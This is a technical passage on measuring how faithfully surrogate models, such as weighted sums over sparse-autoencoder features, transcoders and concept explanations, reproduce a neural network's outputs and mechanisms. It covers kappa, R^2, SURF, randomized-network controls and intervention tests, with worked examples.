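The distortion changes the length of the gradient but not the line it lies on, so a search for formulas whose gradients point the same way can find $g$ without knowing $\phi$. The researchers tested this on networks with a single latent neuron in 12 small problems from mathematics and physics, each with at most 16 input numbers. They found the right formula each time, including the determinant of a two-by-two matrix and the energy of a moving particle. However, they already knew the answers and picked the closest formula from each list of candidates. That formula was often, but not always, the one where the error dropped most steeply, so someone who didn't know the answer would sometimes have picked a different one.

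## Measuring how well the surrogate matches the network

A weighted sum, a tree and a formula can be judged by how closely their outputs match the network's, but no single number fully describes that match. A surrogate can choose the same answers as the network with very different scores, or nearly match the network's scores and still choose different answers.

### Agreement on the answer

The most common measure is label agreement, the share of $n$ inputs on which the surrogate and the network choose the same answer:

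$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\text{the surrogate and the network give } x_i \text{ the same answer}\big].$$

When one answer is rare, even a useless surrogate can have high label agreement. Suppose a chatbot refuses 50 of 1,000 prompts. A surrogate that never predicts a refusal agrees with the chatbot on 95% of the prompts. A surrogate that correctly predicts 30 of the 50 refusals and wrongly predicts refusals on 20 other prompts agrees on only 96%.

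Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_e}{1-A_e},\qquad A_e=\sum_c p_c\,q_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of inputs to which the network gives answer $c$, and $q_c$ is the same share for the surrogate. The surrogate that never predicts a refusal has $A_e = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$, so its kappa is 0. The one that catches 30 refusals has $A_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so its kappa is $0.055/0.095$, or about 0.58. The table adds a surrogate that flags far too many prompts:

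| Surrogate | Refusals caught (recall) | Correct flags (precision) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 50 (0%) | none | 95% | 0 |
| Flags 50 prompts | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 96% | 0.58 |
| Flags 100 prompts | 50 of 50 (100%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 95% | 0.64 |

The surrogate that flags 100 prompts has the highest kappa, although it agrees with the chatbot no more often than the surrogate that flags nothing. An auditor who wants to know what triggers refusals might accept the 50 false alarms among those 100 flags, but someone who wants to predict which harmless prompts the chatbot will refuse might not. Kappa doesn't separate false alarms from missed refusals, so reports should also include precision and recall.

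Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the chatbot refused 500 of the 1,000 prompts and a surrogate again missed 20 refusals and wrongly flagged 20 prompts, agreement would still be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92. In *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, Delgado and Tibau (2019) describe this problem and find cases where the worse of two classifiers has the higher kappa. They compare kappa with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for two possible answers is the ordinary correlation between the answers coded as 0 and 1. They prove that the two measures are equal when the errors are symmetric, as with the surrogate that has 20 misses and 20 false alarms. The measures differ when the errors mostly go one way, as with the surrogate that flags 100 prompts, whose Matthews coefficient is 0.69.

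Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, and neither measure accounts for this. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained networks with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 95% network must agree with the 75% network on at least 70% of inputs, and can agree with the 55% network on at most 60%, although none imitates another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) therefore corrects for the agreement that two models' accuracies alone would produce.

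A similar correction helps with the bird surrogate of Kazhdan and colleagues. The network was 82.7% accurate and the surrogate was 70.8% accurate, so the two would agree on about 59% of images if their mistakes were independent. They agreed on 74.4%, but their mistakes are probably not independent, because some images, such as blurred photographs, are hard for any model.

A surrogate may agree with a network only because both were fitted to the same task. Stanton and colleagues use a control for this in their study of distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". They train another student in the same way from a different teacher, and measure how well it matches the original teacher. A surrogate's builder could likewise train another network on the same task, build a surrogate for it by the same procedure, and compare both surrogates with the original network.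 If both match it equally well, the first surrogate's agreement is no evidence that it captured anything particular to that network.

### Agreement on the score

Label agreement treats a narrow decision and a confident one alike. A surrogate that predicts the network's logit can be judged by $R^2$ instead:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-q(p(x_i))\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^2},$$

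where $\bar f$ is the network's average logit. The denominator is the error of a surrogate that always predicts this average, so $R^2$ has a baseline built in. A value of 0 means no improvement on a constant, and a negative value means that the surrogate is worse than one.

$R^2$ can be high because the surrogate separates the classes, even if it explains nothing within them. Suppose that a network's logits average 3 for Sport articles and −3 for the rest, with equally many articles in each class and a variance of 1 within each. A surrogate that outputs 3 for every Sport article and −3 for every other article has an $R^2$ of 0.9, because it leaves only 1 of the total variance of 10 unexplained. Yet it can't explain why the network is more confident about one Sport article than another. Computing $R^2$ separately for each class would reveal this, since the result would be 0 in both.

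Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Surrogate Fidelity* when they tested how well one language model can stand in for another. They compared the log-odds of Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o on yes-or-no reading questions, where the log-odds is the difference between the logits for the two answers. The squared correlation was 0.66 over all the questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 when they separated the questions by correct answer, so much of the apparent match was agreement on the answers.

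They used the squared correlation because it allows for two models with different scales, but this is a drawback for a surrogate. If the surrogate outputs half of every logit, the squared correlation is still 1, whereas $R^2$ as defined above is 0.75 when the logits average zero and lower when they don't.

### Agreement over all the classes

A classifier with many classes outputs a logit for each, and a surrogate can get the top class right while garbling the others. Let $f_c$ and $q_c$ be the network's and the surrogate's logits for class $c$ out of $C$, and $P_c$ and $Q_c$ the corresponding probabilities. Two measures cover the whole output:

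$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big|f_c(x_i)-q_c(x_i)\big|,\qquad D=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big|P_c(x_i)-Q_c(x_i)\big|.$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average error per logit. The distribution distance $D$ runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two outputs equal. Rank correlation compares only how the two models order the classes, and is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

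The differences show up even on a single article. Suppose that the network's logits for World, Sport, Business and Sci/Tech are 4, 3, 1 and 0:

| Surrogate's logits | Same top class | MAE | $D$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 5, 4 | yes | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | yes | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 1, 3 | yes | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 3.4, 3.5, 1, 0 | no | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

Adding 4 to every logit produces the largest MAE in the table, although it leaves every probability unchanged. Halving the logits keeps the order of the classes but makes the surrogate less confident than the network. Swapping the values for Sport and Sci/Tech does not change the top class, so label agreement does not detect the error. The surrogate with the smallest MAE is the only one that predicts the wrong class, because the network's decision was close enough for a small error to change it.

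Rank correlation has a further weakness when there are many classes. With a hundred classes, most of the ranking is of classes that the network gives almost no probability, and their order hardly matters.

Many studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_c P_c\ln(P_c/Q_c)$, in place of $D$. It has no upper limit, and if the surrogate wrongly gives almost no probability to a single class, that class can dominate the sum. This may help find dangerous misses, but it makes the average hard to interpret. KL divergence also lacks the simple interpretation of $D$, where a value of 0.2 means that a fifth of the probability is assigned to the wrong classes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, also lists the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each output with the average of the two and treats both models alike.

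### SURF and the hidden work of a complex readout

All these measures take the surrogate's readout as given. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja argue that earlier evaluations went wrong in the readout. They examined methods that explain an image classifier using concepts found without labels and score each concept's importance to a class. They use "faithfulness" for the match between the explanation's output and the network's, which this report calls fidelity.

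Testing such an explanation requires a readout, which turns the concepts back into an output. The evaluation used for the ICE method rebuilds the network's activation from the concepts and runs the network's own last layer on it. The one for ConceptSHAP trains a small neural network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild the activation. Kumar and Ahuja object that the readout stands for the reasoning a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that reasoning takes a million parameters, the difficult part is in the readout, where the reader can't see it, and the high score is partly due to the readout rather than the explanation.

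Their measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), uses a readout with nothing to train. If the explanation for class $i$ consists of $K$ concepts, with values $z_{i,k}$ and importances $\alpha_{i,k}$, the predicted logit is

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,z_{i,k}.$$

This form comes from the network's last layer. Apart from a constant, a classifier's logit is

$$w_i\cdot h=\|w_i\|\left(\frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|}\cdot h\right),$$

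which is a single concept, the direction of $w_i$, multiplied by an importance, its length. The last layer is therefore already an explanation of this kind, and a perfect one. SURF scores every other explanation by its MAE and its $D$. Kumar and Ahuja use both because logits have no common scale and dilute errors on the predicted class among all the others, while probabilities emphasize the top class and can hide errors on the rest.

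They tested the measure itself on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The network was a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into 101 kinds of object. One explanation used the network's own last-layer weights. Another kept the correct directions but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1, and another made the directions random too. The table gives label agreement and $D$ under each evaluation:

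| Explanation | SURF | ICE's evaluation | ConceptSHAP's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own weights | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances | 97.5%, 0.862 | 100%, 0 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random directions and importances | 1.3%, 0.883 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

Only SURF got worse at each step. ICE's evaluation ignores the importances, so it gave a perfect score to an explanation in which they were random. ConceptSHAP's evaluation scored the fully random explanation far above the perfect one. (This is the version trained to match the network's class probabilities. Another version, trained on logits, stayed at about 6% agreement throughout.)

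With random importances, SURF's readout still matched the network's class 97.5% of the time, but its distribution distance was 0.862, almost as bad as with a fully random explanation. This is probably because importances below 1 shrink the logits so much that the probabilities become nearly even across the 101 classes, while the top class usually stays slightly ahead. Label agreement alone would not have shown that the importances were meaningless.

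Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods, allowing each five concepts per class. An SAE did best on the object classifier, with a distribution distance $D$ of 0.195 and an MAE of 1.04. Its label agreement was 99.2%, even though its probabilities again had substantial errors. HU-MCD, which represents each concept by a group of directions, had slightly higher label agreement (99.7%), but its $D$ was about twice as large (0.384). When the task was to estimate people's ages from photographs, the SAE's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. The network's own error on the true ages was 5.14 years.

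The SAE did less well on two other object classifiers, according to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*:

| Network | Label agreement | $D$ | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| InceptionV3 | 72.0% | 0.226 | 0.35 |
| VGG11 | 62.4% | 0.567 | 0.47 |

The MAE was lowest for InceptionV3 and highest for ResNet-50, even though the surrogate chose the right class most often for ResNet-50. Logit errors can be compared between surrogates for the same network, but comparing different networks requires $D$ or an MAE divided by the typical spread of each network's logits.

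We can't infer much from these results about how well a large SAE could do, because this one was limited to 505 features, with five active at a time, to match the other methods. Adding more concepts reduced its error at first, but then the error went up and down.

A large $D$ can also come partly from a difference in scale, as with the halved logits in the article example. To check for this, a builder can multiply all the surrogate's logits by a single constant, chosen on separate data, and measure $D$ again. SURF's rule against trainable parameters excludes this constant, but it seems harmless if the builder reports it, since a reader can follow one multiplication.

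### Layers before the last

SURF applies only to the final layer, where the network's own computation is a weighted sum. At earlier layers, we can still compute MAE and $D$ for a fitted surrogate, but we can't tell from a poor score whether the features or the readout caused it.

One way to examine the features separately is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, as Sun and colleagues did with a reward model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, did this for three language models and measured how much the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, changed on held-out text. They used the results to derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text. The limit adds up the model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction, the gap between that loss and the original model's, an allowance for inputs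 that need features outside the set seen during calibration, and margins for sampling error.

They count the SAE as informative enough if this limit is lower than the loss of a predictor that gives every token the same probability. All three models passed, and in Llama-3-8B the later layers passed more easily than the early ones. But this test is very easy to pass. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the uniform predictor's loss is about 17 bits per token, and any working language model does far better. The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can stay the same while the rest of the distribution changes. Comparing the two full distributions, with $D$ or the KL divergence, is a better way to measure fidelity.

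Kumar and Ahuja's objection to ICE's evaluation also applies to this test, because the network's own later layers act as the readout. The test can show that the features retain the necessary information, but not that a person could work out the output from them.

### High fidelity without the network's skill

Even a small shortfall in fidelity can contain what makes the network worth using. Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate, with its $R^2$ of 0.92 against the network, predicted the true costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to them. Eshbaugh calls this kind of $R^2$ the linearity score of a network $f$:

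$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))},$$

where $g$ is the linear function of the raw inputs that best fits the network's outputs. It measures how close the network is to a linear model, whatever the shape of the data. For a network that had learned the curve $x\sin x$ almost perfectly, the score was −0.01, because no straight line follows that curve.

A surrogate can match the network with an $R^2$ of 0.92 and still predict the true costs poorly. The network explained only 9 percentage points more of the variation in the true costs than the directly fitted linear model did (an $R^2$ of 0.87, against 0.78), and the surrogate missed about as much of the variation in the network's outputs (8%). The surrogate's errors in matching the network can also add to the network's own errors. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the true costs, the surrogate's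 typical error on the costs can be as large as $\sqrt{0.13}+\sqrt{0.08}\approx 0.64$ standard deviations, which would put its $R^2$ as low as 0.59. The observed 0.67 is above that limit.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income. The surrogate matched the network equally well in that range and in the richest tenth, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. Its typical error on the true prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 smaller in the richest tenth, because the network itself predicted prices poorly in those areas, which it had not been trained on.

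Distillation research also suggests that how well a model imitates another is a poor guide to how well it does the task. Stanton and colleagues trained a network to imitate another of identical design. Giving the student more examples made it match its teacher better but lowered its accuracy on new images. When the teacher was a group of three networks, a closer match slightly raised accuracy. Later results are also mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students trained on small datasets gained more when they matched the teacher more closely, whereas *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no significant link between the two in language models.

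Whether poor accuracy on true costs counts against a surrogate depends on what it is supposed to explain. If a customer asks why the network quoted a high premium, the relevant comparison is with the network's quotes. The insurance surrogate accounts for most of the variation in those quotes, so its inaccuracy on true costs is not a defect here. Eshbaugh similarly concludes that high fidelity is informative about the network's behavior but not necessarily about what makes its predictions good.

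The result does count against the surrogate if someone wants to know what the network has learned that a simple model misses, as an insurer might before replacing a linear formula with the network. The surrogate's overall $R^2$ then mostly measures what the network shares with the directly fitted linear model. A better test measures how much of the difference between the two the surrogate reproduces. A linear surrogate over the same raw inputs can't reproduce any nonlinear part of that difference, but one over learned features might, because those features can be nonlinear functions of the inputs.

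### Choosing a baseline

$R^2$ compares the surrogate with a constant predictor, which is a weak baseline. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) replaces the constant with any stated reference predictor. For a surrogate over SAE features, useful references include a surrogate of the same size over raw inputs and one over the unmodified activations. If the surrogate does no better than a list of ten keywords, the SAE features have added little.

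Comparing an SAE with a random baseline shows whether its training mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), SAEs with partly random components came close to fully trained ones on standard tests. They scored 0.69 at detecting concepts with a few features, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.79 at reconstructing activations, compared with 0.85. Some of these partly random SAEs kept their decoder directions or encoder weights fixed at random starting values. In others, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This allows a learned component of up to 0.6 of each direction's length, so these SAEs were far from purely random.

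Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. A surrogate over such an SAE could match the network well while explaining its decisions with the wrong features. If a surrogate over partly random features matches the network nearly as well as one over the SAE's learned features, the second surrogate's fidelity is no evidence that the SAE found the network's own features.

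Randomness in a network's output also limits how high fidelity can go. A chatbot that samples its answers may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, and no surrogate can predict those differences. Running the network twice and measuring how well the two runs agree gives a realistic ceiling. Chlenski and colleagues estimated a floor and a ceiling for a related measure, the agreement between two models on how much each sentence affects the answer. Their typical value was 0.451, compared with 0.175 for shuffled data and at least 0.913 for repeated sampling.

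### What a fidelity report should state

Fidelity depends on the inputs, so a report should describe where they came from and how often the network gives each output on them. It should also break the score down by output and by any group that matters, because an average can hide differences between them. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that surrogates for individual predictions matched the network better for some groups of people than for others, and that making the surrogates sparser could widen the gap.

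The test inputs should also not have been used at any earlier stage, including choosing the features, the penalty and any scaling constant. The effective sample can still be small. In the refusal example, the test had 1,000 prompts but only 50 refusals, so the 60% recall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%.

The report should compare the surrogate with a baseline and include at least one measure over all the outputs, such as $D$. It should give the surrogate's size, counting everything between the features and the output: nonzero weights, splits, and any layers that rebuild activations. For the refusal example, with an invented size and $D$, a short report could read:

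The chatbot refused 50 of 1,000 random held-out prompts from last month's traffic. A surrogate that used a weighted sum of 12 features agreed with the chatbot on 96% of the prompts (kappa 0.58), compared with 95% for always predicting an answer. The surrogate correctly predicted 30 of the 50 refusals and wrongly predicted a refusal on 20 other prompts. The average distance between the two models' probabilities was 0.06 over all prompts and 0.41 on the refusals.

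## Testing whether the surrogate gives the network's own reasons

Suppose that two features, each either 0 or 1, always occur together in the data, like the agency mark and the city name in the news example. The network adds 2 to its logit for the first feature and ignores the second. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then fit equally well, but their predictions differ as soon as one feature appears alone:

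| Weights | Both features | First feature alone | Second feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Network | 2 | 2 | 0 |

More data of the same kind can't show that (2, 0) is right, because every new input also has both features or neither. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiable, meaning that more than one answer fits everything they could observe. Getting the same weights on every resample of the data doesn't rule out the problem, since ridge regression would give (1, 1) each time. To find the right weights, the builder needs an input or an internal state that has one feature without the other.

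### An explanation as a set of answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this problem in general terms. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons. Similarly, many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

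The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate and defines the task of finding one by three choices. These are a distribution $\mu$ over the questions that the surrogate must answer, a set $\mathcal E$ of allowed models, and a measure $D$ of the error in an answer. If the network's answer to question $s$ is $a(s)$ and the answer from surrogate $e$ is $a_e(s)$, the surrogate's risk is its average error:

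$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\big[D\big(a(s),\,a_e(s)\big)\big].$$

A question can be about an ordinary input ("what is the logit for this article?") or an intervention ("what would the logit be if this feature were 0?"). The task is identifiable if only one model in $\mathcal E$ has the lowest risk, ignoring differences that don't matter to the user.

In the example, $\mathcal E$ contains all weighted sums of the two features, and $D$ can be the absolute error. If $\mu$ covers only the original data, all three sets of weights have a risk of 0. If instead half the questions concern inputs with both features, a quarter concern the first feature alone and a quarter the second alone, the risks are 0, 0.5 and 1, so only the right weights still have a risk of 0. Fidelity measures, including SURF, usually cover only ordinary inputs, so they can't distinguish these surrogates.

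When at least one allowed model answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect models. Restricting the set of allowed models, $\mathcal E$, can shrink it too, but doesn't always leave the right model. For example, a rule that allows only one nonzero weight excludes (1, 1) and keeps both (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are equally simple.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates non-identifiability from three other failures. Estimation error comes from limited data or arbitrary choices such as a random seed, so a new sample would give different weights. Misspecification means that even the best allowed model fits badly, as when a weighted sum has to handle both "good" and "not bad". The third is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, such as reporting high label agreement as evidence of the network's reasons. A larger sample reduces only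 estimation error. Allowing more complex surrogates can fix misspecification, but it can make non-identifiability worse because more models fit.

Redundancy inside the network can also make a task non-identifiable. In the paper's example, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, both copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting just one node to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who deletes one node at a time might therefore conclude that neither matters. But an explanation that includes only $A$ matches every output, and so does one that includes only $B$.

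Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 makes the network output 1, but an explanation with only $B$ predicts 0. When both nodes are tested this way, only the explanation that includes both fits the results. A test that switches features on as well as off is therefore safer than one that only deletes them.

### Comparing the result with randomized networks

To guard against dead salmons, the paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Let $T$ be any score for how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher computes $T$ for the trained network and for $B$ randomized copies. The $p$-value is

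$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

The paper applied this test to probes for the sentiment of movie reviews in BERT. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish their accuracy at any layer from that of probes on 100 randomized copies. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because a word's identity reveals much about its part of speech and some of that information survives random layers. The comparison therefore measures what the trained layers add.

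A third experiment kept a language model's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. Probes predicting the latitude and longitude of named places reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45 on the word vectors alone and about 0.38 after the last random layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so the trained layers add some geographic information.

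A surrogate needs a slightly different control, because randomizing the whole network also changes the outputs that the surrogate should reproduce. A builder can fit a readout from a randomized copy's features to the original network's outputs, then compare the readout's fidelity with the real surrogate's. If they are close, the real surrogate's fidelity comes mostly from information already present in the input. The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, and random concepts in a concept bottleneck model, serve a similar purpose.

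*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of correction a low bar. A surrogate with weights of (1, 1) could pass easily, since the trained network does compute the first feature. The control can expose a surrogate that reflects nothing the network computes, but it can't determine which of two surrogates gives the network's own reasons when both reflect something the network computes.

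### A stand-in that memorizes

Even a model that imitates a single layer can match the layer's outputs by a different method. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses many features, with only a few active at once, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers use transcoders as readable replacements for layers, so it matters whether a transcoder computes the output the same way the layer does.

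Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, tested this on a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The right explanation has two features for each input, one for positive values and one for negative. In the training data, each input was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the right features.

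Olah then made one data point appear repeatedly. This point, $p$, has the value 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature of the form

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x-b),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants. It is active on $p$ and outputs $p$. The transcoder still had features for the first three inputs, but their directions had rotated so that they were inactive on the repeated point. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorized something that the layer had not.

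Training favors memorizing $p$ because it rewards sparsity, and the correct solution needs three active features for $p$ while memorizing needs only one. In Olah's experiments, the strength of the effect depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how heavily training penalized active features.

For example, suppose $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$. On $p$, the memorizing feature correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three positions. On the nearby input (1, 1, 0.5), with zeros elsewhere, the layer outputs (1, 1, 0.5), but the memorizing feature alone would output (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because a change in any of the three inputs changes all three outputs.

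The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input, makes this visible at $p$ itself. For the first three inputs and outputs, the two tables are

$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{memorized}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah therefore added a penalty for the squared difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. Computing whole Jacobians is expensive, so the penalty compares their effects on random vectors $v$, which gives the same result on average up to a constant factor:

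$$\mathbb E_v\,\big\|J_{\text{layer}}\,v-J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\big\|^2.$$

With this penalty, the memorizing feature disappeared, though the features for the first three inputs stayed slightly rotated. Olah presents the work as preliminary and notes that a transcoder could reduce the penalty artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative offsets, which affect the Jacobian while barely being active. In a real network, where many features share the same neurons, matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable, because the sharing adds small entries that don't belong to the mechanism of interest.

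The same idea gives a quick check on a linear surrogate. The surrogate's derivative with respect to feature $j$ is its weight $\beta_j$, which the builder can compare with how fast the network's logit changes as the activation moves along the decoder direction $d_j$. In the opening example, the network's derivatives would be 2 and 0, which rules out the weights (1, 1) and (0, 2). Checking a tree requires larger changes, since its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold.

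### Several steps that look like one

Transcoders can also hide intermediate steps. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed at one layer can contribute directly to the outputs of all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a small network whose mechanism is known, that such a transcoder can represent a multi-step calculation as a sum of single steps.

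For example, suppose a network outputs "yes" if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines the results. Only 4 of the 16 possible inputs produce "yes", so a cross-layer transcoder can use one first-layer feature for each of them and write the answer directly to the second layer's output. The transcoder is then right on all 16 inputs without representing the second step. Cutting the connection between the network's layers makes the network fail, although the transcoder's features suggest that nothing passes through that connection.

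Common sparsity penalties encourage this shortcut. Once an early feature is active, having it write to another layer adds little to the penalty, while activating a second feature later adds more. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where analyses with ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes point to sharply different mechanisms for the same behavior. This difference doesn't show which transcoder is wrong. A surrogate that uses a cross-layer transcoder's features could attribute a later layer's computation to an early feature.

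### Predicted and actual effects of an intervention

The most direct test of a surrogate is to change a feature inside the network and compare the result with the surrogate's prediction. For deletion, the builder computes two numbers for each input on which feature $j$ is active:

$$\hat\Delta_j=q(z\text{ with }z_j=0)-q(z),\qquad \Delta_j=F(h-z_jd_j)-F(h).$$

Here $F$ runs the rest of the network from the activation $h$. The first number is the change the surrogate predicts, which is $-\beta_jz_j$ for a weighted sum, and the second is the change that actually occurs. Subtracting only $z_jd_j$ leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If the builder instead feeds the network an edited reconstruction, they should compare the output with the output from an unedited reconstruction. Otherwise, the measured change will include the effect of the SAE's errors.

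In the worked example with three features and a linear last step, a single intervention shows that one of the surrogate's weights has the wrong sign, even though its fidelity was perfect. Regression gave feature 3 a weight of −0.4 because the feature occurred together with something the SAE missed. The feature's true weight is +0.4. When the feature is at 0.5, the surrogate predicts that deleting it will raise the logit by 0.2, but the network's logit falls by 0.2.

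Weights calculated from the last layer always pass this test, because $w\cdot(h-z_jd_j)-w\cdot h$ equals $-(w\cdot d_j)z_j$ by algebra. Passing is informative only if the surrogate could have failed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for its graphs of interactions between transcoder features, where the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph's prediction when attention is held fixed. The informative test is whether the change carries through to later features and the output as predicted.

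Their method also shows why a perfect match on outputs is little evidence that a surrogate shares the network's mechanism. For each prompt, they build a replacement for the language model out of transcoder features, then add back the transcoder's errors as constants. The replacement's outputs on that prompt therefore match the model's exactly, whether or not the two work the same way. They define "mechanistic faithfulness" as how similarly the two respond to changes.

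Researchers deleted features in an 18-layer language model on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the deletion. When they made the same change in the model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. A surrogate built on features from an early layer has to predict an effect many layers later, where this replacement was least accurate.

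### Weights that do not predict effects

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran a similar test on simple readouts. They fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network that used 32,768 SAE features from the middle of GPT-2 small to predict whether a movie review was positive. They then increased 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

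They ranked the features by the regression's weights and by SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. These are the rank correlations with the measured effects for the regression:

| Ranking | With the size of the effect | With its direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, averaged over reviews | 0.26 | −0.05 |

The weights gave some indication of the direction of a feature's effect on GPT-2, and average SHAP values gave some indication of its size, but neither indicated both. Average SHAP values probably missed the direction because SHAP measures a feature relative to its typical value, so its contributions are positive on some reviews and negative on others and largely cancel out in the average. For the small neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but none of them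 significantly predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between explanation methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

These results don't show that a well-made surrogate would do as badly. Xie and Al-Moubayed fitted their readouts to human sentiment labels, not to GPT-2's preference between the two words, so there was no particular reason to expect the readouts to predict that preference. The preference was also a noisy measure of sentiment. It moved in the expected direction only 77% of the time when they deleted the one sentiment word in a sentence, and 70% of the time when they added a clause with clear sentiment. A fairer test would fit the readout to the same logit difference used to measure the intervention's effect.

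The study also shows that including inactive features can distort the comparison between explanation methods. With inactive features included, the size of deletion effects had a correlation of 0.41 with SHAP values for an individual review and −0.27 with average SHAP values. But many features with large average values were inactive in any given review, and deleting an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, so the individual values no longer had an advantage. A surrogate's score can be inflated in the same way if the test includes thousands of inactive features, so the score should cover only active ones.

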